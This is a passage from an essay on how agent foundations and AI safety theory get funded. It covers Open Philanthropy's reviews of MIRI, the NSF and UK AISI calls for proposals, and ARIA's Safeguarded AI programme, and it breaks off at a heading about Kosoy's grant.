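Soares also gave *Optimal Predictors* a 25% chance of a "good" verdict from external reviewers, *Inductive Coherence* 20%, the HOL paper 10% and *Asymptotic Convergence* 8%. The HOL paper was the one that impressed its reviewer, so he predicted the general tone of the reviews better than he predicted which paper would do best. He expected the reception of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble its reviews from IJCAI, a large AI conference, where reviewers could follow the mathematics but were unsure whether it was hard or what it was for. He had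 also given a chance of at least 40% to a game theory paper that Open Philanthropy did not include.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had given a reason to expect poor reviews. He argued that progress in AI safety at this stage consists mostly of stating problems clearly, and that the useful part of a solution will probably be so simple that reviewers will think they could have come up with it themselves. One question Open Philanthropy put to external reviewers was how long someone else would take to get similar results "if working on these questions". If Yudkowsky was right, this question was badly suited to the field, because it gave researchers no credit for finding the questions.

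When the grant was announced, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and said most of the criticisms were reasonable. Soares accepted that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* was a bit lax, and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. He rejected some other points. When one reviewer asked why the paper didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records, Soares replied that an example in the paper was built to show this method failing.

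Soares's main defence was that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* belonged together. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a method that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared in π so far. Soares agreed that neither method was very interesting alone. Surprisingly, the simplest ways of achieving the two aims were incompatible, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction. He had counted the two papers as a single result, but each external report dealt with only one of them.

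### The 2017 reversal

MIRI released the logical induction paper in September 2016. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and it depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the machine learning community generally regarded as outstanding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants since then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

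The review did not persuade the technical advisors. Given their combined opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and said it would not generally give another lab a comparable grant based on one such review.

### Weak work or a weak test?

The reviewers judged technical quality fairly well. They recognised the strongest paper, found real gaps in a proof and made criticisms that MIRI mostly accepted. The suspicion that nobody can tell how close an early answer is to the final one was also reasonable, since Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar limitation for logical induction. The reviewers were worse at predicting where the work would lead. One external reviewer did not expect *Asymptotic Convergence* to lead to significant further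 research, but by MIRI's account it had already helped produce MIRI's best result. The reviewer may still have been right that the paper's particular algorithm was a dead end.

The reviewers complained that the *Inductive Coherence* procedure was far too slow to use. Soares replied that earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so a very slow procedure was progress. Both sides had the mathematics right, but they disagreed about whether the work was relevant to making AI safer, and later praise for logical induction as mathematics does not settle that question.

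MIRI's forecast affects how much a funder should learn from the reviews. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer praises 20% of papers that represent real progress and 10% of those that don't. If a funder starts out 50% confident that a paper represents real progress, an unfavourable review should lower that only to 47%, because most reviews are unfavourable either way, while a favourable review should raise it to 67%. On these assumptions, it was reasonable for Open Philanthropy to give limited weight to several poor reviews in 2016 and much more to one good review in 2017.

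The danger in this reasoning is that a funder could keep asking reviewers until one praises the work. With the same figures and ten independent reviewers, at least one would praise the work 89% of the time if it was real progress and 65% of the time if it wasn't. Learning only that at least one of the ten praised it should raise the funder's confidence that it was real progress from 50% to 58%. Open Philanthropy did not publish the favourable review or report how many people it had consulted about logical induction, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review should have counted.

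### What a public panel would have done

A panel that averaged scores would very probably have rejected a general proposal for agent foundations in 2016. "Nontrivial, but unimpressive" is about a 3 on the five-point scale in the previous section's example, where the payline was 3.9. A golden ticket would not have helped, since none of the external reviewers seems to have been enthusiastic about the agenda as a whole.

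A narrower proposal might have succeeded. The reviewer of the HOL paper recommended supporting follow-on work built around real software. A panel in formal verification, which is concerned with proving programs correct, could have funded that work without taking a position on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute was already supporting Kumar's follow-on project. But a grant of this kind would have covered the part of MIRI's work closest to an established discipline, and probably not logical induction.

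In 2017 the outcome would have depended on the voting rule. If one of five reviewers gave the proposal a 5, the other four would have needed to average more than 3.6 for it to reach the payline, which is unlikely if they were as doubtful as Open Philanthropy's advisors. With a golden ticket, the reviewer who gave it a 5 could have funded it alone, if officials had put that reviewer on the panel.

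Averaging does not always defeat a divisive applicant, however. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes a method Open Philanthropy later adopted, in which staff and trusted outside advisors each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and the foundation averaged the amounts. If one of five members would give an organisation $5 million and the others nothing, it gets $1 million, whereas averaging scores against a payline would leave it with nothing. This committee set the size of MIRI's 2019 general support grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* puts at $2,652,500 over two years. The method suits a funder dividing money among a few organisations it already knows. A research council with hundreds of project proposals would find it harder to use, because many projects cannot go ahead on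 a fifth of their budget.

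## What public calls for AI safety research require of applicants

In a call for proposals, a funder explains what it will pay for, who may apply and what an application must contain. The call's rules can disqualify a project before any reviewer reads it, and they influence which projects researchers propose. An American call in 2023 and a British one in 2025 both invited theoretical work on AI safety, but the British one was much more open to agent foundations.

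The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine grants a year, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards this. Open Philanthropy had once funded MIRI despite doubting its research, but it could not make that kind of choice here because NSF ran the peer review and chose which proposals to fund, while its partners could only observe.

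NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for research on the safety of systems with machine learning components, such as self-driving cars. Parts of the call would encourage an alignment theorist. Its list of undesirable behaviours includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is roughly what alignment researchers mean by misalignment. NSF also invited theories that went beyond particular problems, and it accepted mathematical proof as evidence of safety. But the theories had to apply to state-of-the-art learning systems. NSF would consider the programme a success if future developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems were safe to deploy.

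### Logical uncertainty under NSF's four headings

Suppose a group wants to improve on logical induction, whose users cannot calculate how long to wait for a reliable probability. The group proposes to look for a narrower class of statements, such as claims about what certain programs will output, for which it can prove a useful limit on the wait. It argues that this would matter in practice because an AI system checking its successor's code would have to act on unproved beliefs about that code.

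NSF allowed 15 pages for the project description. It returned proposals without review if they lacked sections headed "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation". Reviewers judged the remaining proposals on the content of these sections and on NSF's usual criteria of intellectual merit and benefit to society.

Under "Components", applicants had to describe the learning parts of the system they were studying and justify the choice. A logical inductor learns by adjusting its prices as a theorem prover supplies new results. NSF also allowed foundational learning systems that others might later apply in many areas. The group could therefore fill in this section honestly, though a reviewer would notice that the inductor was not part of any larger system.

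The "Rationale" requirement is much harder to meet. NSF wanted a plain-language account of "end-to-end" safety, covering the whole system, with error bounds if the account was mathematical. The group can say precisely what makes a set of prices good, but the prices represent only an agent's beliefs. To show that an agent with good beliefs would behave safely, the group would also need a theory of how an agent should act on its beliefs. The agent that took five dollars instead of ten shows how badly that step can go wrong. To write an honest rationale, the group would have to solve a later problem in agent foundations before starting on this one.

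The "Safety Plan" had to state the assumptions under which the system would be safe and give a technique for checking how far it had the promised properties. The assumptions, such as that the theorem prover makes no mistakes, are easy to state. The technique is harder to provide, because the logical induction criterion concerns what traders could gain over unlimited time. After any finite number of days every trader has gained a finite amount, so no record of actual prices can show whether a system meets the criterion. If the project succeeded, its limit on waiting times would make some testing possible, but the group had to describe the test before it had the limit.

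A proposal could instead offer a formal proof that its own algorithm meets the criterion. NSF allowed interactive techniques, which would plausibly include software for checking proofs. The proof would not show whether an AI system built differently also meets the criterion.

"Validation" meant simulation, prototyping and integration with actual learning-enabled systems, including small ones. The larger grants, from $800,001 to $1.5 million over up to four years, required experiments on an actual system, and NSF would return without review any proposal that lacked them. The smaller grants, up to $800,000 over three years, were slightly more flexible. An agent foundations group might simulate a few dozen traders betting on the digits of π. Reviewers could fairly reply that this simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test whether it makes any AI system safer.

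The group could write a much stronger application by instead studying whether simple trading programs can exploit the probabilities that a language model assigns to mathematical statements. The language model would be the component, consistent probabilities would be the safety property, and the traders would provide the test. This experiment would be worthwhile and would borrow an idea from logical induction, but the researchers would be giving up their search for a better theory of logical uncertainty in order to get funded.

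### What NSF funded

NSF announced 11 projects totaling $10.9 million. At least five concern vehicles, robots, power grids or other autonomous systems. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, then improve it to prevent repeat failures. A group from Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to study how learning-based control of power systems performs during unusual events.

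The most theoretical project, Harvard's *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, aimed for deployment methods with mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. NSF was therefore willing to fund theory, even about long-term risks, when it concerned a recognisable kind of AI system. None of the 11 summaries describes work on idealised agents.

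This is only weak evidence that the four headings kept agent foundations out. The rejected proposals are not public, and perhaps nobody in the field applied, since the rules would have given researchers good reason not to.

### The Alignment Project's five criteria

The UK AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, called for research on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and on designing systems that do not attempt them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these problems into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Applicants could also propose work outside the listed areas.

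UK AISI's Alignment Project clearly welcomed theoretical work. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), officials state that they have no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and that they accept research papers as deliverables. In statements published by UK AISI, two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, endorse the search for provable guarantees.

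UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out five criteria. The imagined proposal on logical uncertainty would do better against these than under NSF's headings:

| Criterion | What applicants had to show | The imagined proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A well-defined problem that serves the project's aims | Defensible, though the link to safer AI is long |
| Feasible | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes | Clear objective, but the theorem may be false |
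| Innovative | Original work that is more than an incremental improvement | Strong |
| Actionable | Tangible outputs, with a route to practical use, policy or safer AI development | A paper is a tangible output, but the route is weak |
| Able to deliver | A suitable team with a record of research and a reasonable budget | Depends on how assessors regard earlier work in a tiny field |

AISI required an application to pass all five criteria, which is stricter than averaging for a proposal with one serious weakness. On the five-point scale used earlier, a proposal with four 5s and a 2 averages 4.4, above the payline of 3.9. If a 2 counts as a fail, AISI would reject the same proposal, however innovative it is.

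The word "actionable" poses the most obvious risk to agent foundations. AISI wanted applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators, and neither has much immediate use for a theorem about ideal reasoners. The wording would let a generous assessor accept that the theorem might help later researchers develop safer systems. But when an applicant asked which criteria mattered most, officials replied that proposals showing relevance, feasibility and practical impact were most likely to reach the shortlist, provided they were also sound and novel.

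### The research sponsor

AISI shortlisted applicants based on brief expressions of interest. It then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the full application. Sponsors could suggest changes to the objectives, methods and budget. They also assessed the expressions of interest, but did not sit on the final panel because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias".

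This arrangement allows for the long conversations that MIRI had thought its reviewers would need. A sponsor with a background in alignment could help the applicant explain the motivation to a panel of outsiders. However, an unusual proposal had to pass the first assessment before the applicant got this help.

Sponsors could also change the research. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their "theory of change", their account of how the research would lead to practical benefits. This advice is probably useful to an economist new to AI. An agent foundations researcher might receive equally sensible advice to choose a question with a shorter route to application, and anyone who wants the grant has a strong reason to agree, even if nobody insists.

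### Milestones, payment and eligibility

Successful applicants had to report against milestones, usually with monthly calls to their sponsor. AISI paid them monthly in arrears after receiving their reports, and made a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. At the end of a project, its staff checked whether the researchers had achieved all the agreed outcomes. If researchers could not complete a project and had no valid reason, the funders might stop paying or ask for part of the money back. UK AISI's *Grants* describes similar payment terms for the Challenge Fund, an earlier and smaller scheme, so AISI did not design them specially for alignment research.

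Payment in arrears is a minor inconvenience for a university, but a small nonprofit has to cover a month's salaries before it receives anything. Short grants are a bigger problem. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, by comparison, supports its biomedical researchers for seven years. A group could prove a well-chosen theorem within two years, but it might easily need that long to work out which theorem to prove.

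The rules on who could apply were less restrictive. NSF accepted proposals only from US universities and US nonprofits such as independent research laboratories, so an organisation like MIRI might have qualified, but a researcher working alone could not apply. AISI accepted universities, companies, nonprofits and independent teams from any country.

AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the organisation hosting the grant for as long as the funding lasted, which excluded most PhD students from leading a project. It said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive and manage the money, but warned that people without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to be approved. Someone who had spent several years on agent foundations outside a university could therefore probably meet the hosting requirement,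 but might struggle to show such evidence.

### What the Alignment Project funded

AISI's government-led Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By the time it announced the winners, its funding had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that its contribution did not influence the selection, and that it wanted outside researchers to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas".

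Announcements from AISI, Stanford University and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR describe nine of the projects. Three are mainly theoretical:

- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues will apply the economics of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what an AI system should remember or forget.
- Zhijing Jin will use game theory to seek provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.
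- Benjamin Van Roy will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI system, as Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* explains.

Three more projects are largely statistical. They concern what data is needed to learn people's honest preferences, how well corrective training works, and how to estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. Another two come from physics. One develops a more predictable way of training AI models, and the other uses simulated particle-physics data to test theories of learning. In the ninth, the nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

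All nine draw on an established discipline, and none is agent foundations, meaning a theory of idealised agents. Van Roy's project comes closest. It aims at a general model of misalignment that isn't tied to a product, so AISI evidently did not take "actionable" to mean a tool that companies could use soon. But Van Roy is a Stanford professor, and the model concerns training, which machine learning researchers already study. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) describes three further grantees, who work on the safety and security of machine learning. The organisations presumably chose to publicise projects that were easy to explain, so these examples are a poor guide to how many of the 60 are theoretical, but they show that a government-led call can fund quite abstract work on alignment.

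UK AISI also attracted theorists by describing a safety problem in the language of their own, mature field. Its research agenda includes the question of whether safety mechanisms would still work if an AI system could take actions that its designers had not anticipated. The agenda suggests using ideas from a 2005 paper by Bergemann and Morris on designing rules that depend less on the designer's assumptions. Bergemann and Morris, two leading members of that field, applied successfully. It is difficult to do the same for agent foundations because researchers there are still working out what the problem is.

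### The cost of applying

If each application takes *d* days and a fraction *s* of applications succeed, researchers together spend *d*/*s* days for every grant. A two-stage process reduces this, because most unsuccessful applicants write only the short form. Suppose, with invented figures, that AISI's expression of interest took 3 days and the full application another 15. With 800 applicants, 101 full applications and 60 grants, the cost per grant would be

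(800 × 3 + 101 × 15) / 60 ≈ 65 days

If all 800 had completed both forms, the figure would have been 240 days. Sixty-five days is a fairly small amount of work for a grant averaging about £450,000.

Researchers who are less likely to succeed would spend more time on applications for each grant they win. If only one agent foundations proposal in 50 reached the shortlist, and half of those shortlisted won, the field would have to submit 100 expressions of interest and two full applications for each grant. That would take 330 working days, or about a year and a half of one person's time, in a field with few researchers. These researchers would be wise to apply only with projects that already resemble work in a neighbouring discipline.

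The UK's AISI also gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so a theorist rejected at the first stage could not tell whether the assessors doubted the mathematics, the relevance or the team. NSF, by contrast, sends applicants the full text of their reviews, with the reviewers' names removed.

### The second round

When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it said that applications for another round would open in summer 2026. By August, it had updated the website for *The Alignment Project* to say that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

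AISI gave no reason for the change. In June, members of the team that had run the project, including AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, had helped found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Their announcement does not link the founding to the cancelled round. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised Resolution $160 million in July, nearly five times the Alignment Project's total. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

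A researcher who had revised a rejected proposal for the second round would have had nowhere to send it. This is a particular problem for a field that needs long-term funding, because one successful call is not a reliable source of money. The Alignment Project also seems to have depended heavily on a few officials who understood alignment theory. Resolution now lists agent foundations among its areas of interest.

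### Milestones that theorists can honestly offer

Nobody can honestly promise to prove a particular theorem by June, since the theorem may be false. But a researcher can promise work that a funder will be able to check however the question turns out. A one-year plan for the imagined project on logical uncertainty might have these milestones:

| Month | Milestone | What the funder can check |
|---|---|---|
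| 2 | A survey of the problem, written for learning theorists | Whether a learning theorist can follow it |
| 5 | Three candidate definitions of a useful limit on waiting times, applied to ten test cases named in the proposal | The result for each case |
| 9 | For each definition, a proof that some procedure satisfies it, a proof that none can, or an account of the failed attempts | The proofs, by computer |
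| 12 | A paper recommending one definition or explaining why all three failed | The argument, by asking an independent expert |

A survey is the safest thing for an applicant to promise. It is also more useful in agent foundations than in most fields, because it could make more people able to referee later proposals. But a researcher can write a good survey without making progress on the problem, so a funder should not accept one every year.

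Producing a definition by a deadline is easier than getting it right. Naming the test cases in advance makes the milestone more demanding. For instance, a definition might have to give sensible results for the digits of π and for a program that reasons about its own output. The researchers could choose easy cases, but a well-informed sponsor could add some difficult ones before the grant began.

Counterexamples and impossibility proofs should count as success. Garrabrant and colleagues found that three desirable properties of a reasoner were incompatible, which was an important result. If a grant had paid only for a procedure with all three, that result would have counted as a missed milestone.

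Funders also need a rule for mistakes. Under a milestone grant, Wentworth and Lorell might have reported their flawed proof as complete and been paid before they found the error. A funder that then demanded the money back would give researchers a reason not to look for errors. AISI's exception for "valid reasons" could protect researchers, but applicants would be wise to agree in writing that a false conjecture counts as one.

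The weak point in this plan is that an account of failed attempts is enough to meet the month 9 milestone, so the researchers can hardly miss it. Removing that option would make them promise to settle a question that may be beyond them. The funder can ask for a detailed account, and a good sponsor can usually tell serious attempts from token ones, but this again depends on the sponsor's judgement.

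### What machine-checked proofs settle

Researchers can remove most doubts about correctness by using a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof assistant would have rejected the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* until its gaps were filled. A funder could release a payment when the check succeeds, without asking a panel to read the mathematics.

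AI systems now prove hard theorems themselves. Resolution gives the example of AI disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. This ability could make short grants more suitable for theory than they were in 2016. If a group can use AI to find out within weeks which of twenty definitions are worth pursuing, it can more credibly promise results in a year.

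Somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses what the researchers meant. If they accidentally write a definition that contradicts itself, nothing satisfies it, and the proof assistant will accept a proof of any claim about whatever satisfies it. An expert can usually spot such errors by reading the definitions and the final statement, which is far less work than reading the whole proof.

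Judging whether the theorem matters for safety is much harder than checking its proof. A computer could check that the procedure in *Logical Induction* meets its criterion, but that would have given Open Philanthropy's advisers no reason to change their minds about the theorem's relevance.

As proofs become easier to produce, some milestones may even become less informative. A requirement to deliver three new theorems in six months used to guarantee some skilled work, but a researcher can now get AI to prove three theorems about a definition that nobody needs. A funder that counts theorems would reward the part of the research that has become easiest.

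Resolution's founders argue that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. They plan to combine theory with experiments and use each to check for false progress in the other. This is a good approach when a theory makes predictions about AI models that researchers can train, but much of agent foundations makes no such predictions yet.

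Another sign of a good definition is that other researchers use it to solve problems it wasn't designed for. This is better evidence than a count of theorems, but it may take many years to appear. A funder that must decide within a few months will need someone whose judgement it trusts to say which definitions are worth studying.

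## Programme directors who fund on their own judgement: ARIA's mathematics grants

Agencies such as DARPA and ARIA rely on the judgement of programme directors, who are usually technical experts on contracts of a few years. Each director argues in a thesis that some ambitious goal is within reach and that other funders are neglecting it. Outside experts comment on the proposals, but the director doesn't need their approval. The director picks projects that complement one another, meets the researchers regularly, and can redirect or stop the work.

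ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, copied DARPA's model. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that ARPA-E's head formally approves each grant but almost always follows the programme director's recommendation. Directors serve for three years and cannot make a career at the agency, so they gain little from a record of safe choices. These short terms may matter as much as the formal power to choose grants. Officers at the US National Science Foundation could once choose grants on their own judgement too, but they left most of the money available for this unspent. The Good Science Project, a newsletter on research funding, suggests that agency staff often believe science requires peer review and are reluctant to act without it.

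### DARPA's questions

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s, drew up a list of questions for anyone proposing research, now known as the Heilmeier catechism. In paraphrase, they are:

- What are you trying to do, in plain words?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
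- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What are the midterm and final exams that would show success?

Researchers in agent foundations can answer more of these questions than one might expect. Take the imagined project from the previous section, which seeks a limit on how long users of logical induction must wait for a reliable probability. Its researchers can easily explain their aim, the gap in existing theory and what is new in their approach. The main risk is that no useful limit exists, and the cost is a few salaries. The researchers can say how long they will work on the problem, though not how long a solution will take. They can also name test cases in advance to serve as exams.

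The question "Who cares?" is much harder to answer. The group would have to argue that future AI systems will act on unproved beliefs, that better theory will reach the people who build those systems, and that it will arrive in time. Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted arguments of this kind even when they admired the mathematics.

Under a programme director, though, an applicant may not have to make that case alone. The director has already answered "who cares?" for the whole programme in the thesis, so the applicant only has to show that the project would contribute to it. This is a great advantage, but only for theorists whose problems appear in a director's thesis.

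### What directors did at ARPA-E

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores, but its directors may ignore them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the directors' choices with those a panel would have made. They examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. On average, three outside reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and directors selected 31% of the proposals.

Goldstein and Kearney then took 165 completed projects, worth $393 million, and found that 55% would have gone unfunded if ARPA-E had funded the same number of proposals in order of average score. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%, so the directors did give the reviewers some weight.

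They also tended to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers. One of the study's statistical models estimates how a proposal's chance of selection changes with its average score and with the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of how far reviewers disagreed:

change in chance = 0.251 × (change in average) + 0.137 × (change in standard deviation)

This can be applied to the three proposals used earlier to illustrate panel averaging. The divisive proposal, scored 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1, has a lower average than the conventional one with five 4s, but its standard deviation is 1.95 instead of 0. An ARPA-E director would be about 17 percentage points more likely to fund it than the conventional one. The weak proposal with one admirer, scored 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, would be about 31 points less likely to be funded than the conventional one. Golden tickets would let either of them through, while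 a director who reads the reviews seems better able to tell them apart.

These are rough figures, and the estimate for disagreement is no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney drop proposals with fewer than three reviews. They have more robust evidence that a high score from at least one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, and that a low score from another did little harm once they accounted for the high score. Reviewers' ratings of the applicants' qualifications had little or no relationship to selection, which is encouraging for people without a conventional academic record.

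The projects that reviewers had ranked too low for funding did about as well as the others on most short-term measures, including publications and private investment. But with 165 projects the comparison is imprecise. The better-scored projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points more likely to produce at least one publication, with a margin of error from roughly 20 points more likely to 9 points less likely. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Nobody knows what the highly scored proposals that directors passed over would have achieved. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

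The study is therefore good evidence that directors use their freedom and that the results are not obviously worse. It is weaker evidence about funding theory. ARPA-E's battery programme aimed for a system that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour when the usual price was $800 to $1,200, and anyone could check whether a team had met that target. A director funding agent foundations would have to judge the target as well as the attempts to reach it.

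### The theory ARIA wanted

Britain's Parliament created ARIA by statute, and the science ministry sponsors it (ARIA, 2025). In early 2024, one of its programme directors, David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as "davidad", published the thesis for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme.

Dalrymple did not propose to make a powerful AI system trustworthy in general. He wanted people to describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics, state which outcomes were unacceptable, and have AI produce a controller together with a proof that it would keep the risk low enough. Since nobody knows exactly how the world behaves, the description would be a whole class C of probability models, and the proof would have to cover all of them:

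P(harm) ≤ r for every P in C

where r is the level of risk that society accepts.

Suppose a hospital loses power only if two supply lines fail in the same year. Engineers know that each line has a 1% to 3% chance of failing that year, but not whether one storm could bring down both. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both lines is at most 0.09%. If the lines always fail together, it could be 3%. With r set at 1%, an engineer who assumed independence would approve the system. An engineer following Dalrymple's rule would reject it, because C includes the possibility that one storm brings down both lines.

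Engineers and scientists use many incompatible kinds of model, such as differential equations for power lines and Markov processes for systems that jump randomly between states. The theory strand was supposed to overcome this obstacle by supplying a shared formal language for world models, safety specifications and proofs. In its call for theorists, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA said it hoped to end up with one dissertation-length definition, which other teams would turn into software. It compared the intended effect to that of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most modern databases.

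ARIA was especially interested in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics concerned with how structures relate and combine. It also welcomed work on "imprecise probability", which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, as in the hospital example. Kosoy's agenda relies heavily on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of this kind. That overlap is probably why part of agent foundations fitted a programme about certifying power grids.

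### Easier terms for theorists

ARIA asked much less of each project than of the strand as a whole. Applicants had to pick a "plausibly critical" problem, meaning one that the best route to the shared language might well require solving. They did not have to show that a complete route existed, whereas NSF's applicants had to give an end-to-end account of safety.

Applicants had to define the problem by formal criteria that a proof assistant could in principle check, and to compare two or three ways of approaching it. They set their own tests of success. ARIA's example was proving three properties of a construction, with a date by which the researchers expected a positive answer if there was one. If the problem turned out to be the wrong one, they could change it after talking to the programme director. This comes close to what a preparadigmatic field needs, since the main result of a year's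 work is often finding out that the question was wrong.

ARIA also expected good proposals to be strong on some of its criteria and weaker on others, whereas UK AISI rejected any application that failed one of its five criteria. Individuals could apply to ARIA's call, which opened on 11 April 2024 and closed on 28 May, with decisions planned for 10 July.

Researchers still had to report briefly each quarter and meet one another to make their ideas compatible. Twice a year, ARIA surveyed them confidentially about whose work they were using and who was good to work with. It described the survey as a way to approximate each project's "Shapley value", a measure from game theory. A project's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining the programme, taken over every possible order in which the projects could join. If two theories are worth nothing apart and 10 together, each gets 5.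 A third theory that adds nothing to any combination gets 0, however deep its theorems are. The measure rewards collaboration, but it could easily undervalue a theorist whose ideas nobody else in the programme is ready to use.

### Who got grants, and how large they were

The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects. Most of their leaders work in university departments, on subjects such as probabilistic programming and software verification. Six projects have leaders outside universities:

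| Project | Leader | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-Theoretic AI Safety | Vanessa Kosoy, ALTER | Closed |
| Philosophical Applied Category Theory | David Corfield, independent | Active |
| Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Matteo Capucci, independent | Active |
| Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | Active |
| True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, GLAIVE | Closed |
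| Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification | Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg Ltd | Closed |

Kosoy's grant is the clearest case of agent foundations among the 22. The others mostly fund work on tools for describing and checking systems, rather than on what an ideal agent is.

ARIA's calls give budgets for the whole theory strand, not for single grants. ARIA planned to spend up to £3.5 million in the first year on 10 to 16 awards, or about £220,000 to £350,000 each, and estimated £1.9 million for a second phase. Together these come to £5.4 million, which is about 9% of the programme's £59 million and would average roughly £245,000 across 22 projects. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for funds, Kosoy says her group spent about $400,000 in a year and names ARIA and four philanthropic sources as funders, so ARIA paid for only part of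 even this small group.

### The change of direction

The programme's largest single item was to be an £18 million award to a new or affiliated non-profit, which would develop the machine learning that Dalrymple's scheme required. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing for the competition, though others could enter too. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required a 30-to-50-page proposal and conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

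ARIA then cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities he had planned to pay for now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably select no winner, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

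The decision looks sound, since AI systems now prove hard theorems without help from such a laboratory. A research council with a panel already in place would probably have found it harder to stop. But stopping so quickly hurt the applicants, who had been lining up staff, governance plans and outside money when ARIA cancelled the award close to the deadline.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in fields such as energy and redirected that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on Safeguarded AI since before its launch, took over as programme director. ARIA said that the contracts, funding and objectives of the theory and tooling teams would stay the same.

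In May 2026, Ammann set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million would go to tooling, the part of the programme that includes the theory strand and software for storing and checking proofs. The tools would be applied first to cybersecurity. The pace of AI progress was again part of the reason. Ammann also thought governments were now less likely to agree in time to require that powerful AI be used only behind a mathematical gatekeeper, so she put more weight on making society resilient.

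The theorists' task hardly changed. Ammann still wanted a reference definition of the shared language, still favoured category theory, and if anything asked for more generality, including systems with infinitely many dimensions. Her reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on proving that a whole system is stable by combining proofs about its parts. The work is abstract, but its use in engineering is easy to see.

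### What happened to Kosoy's grant

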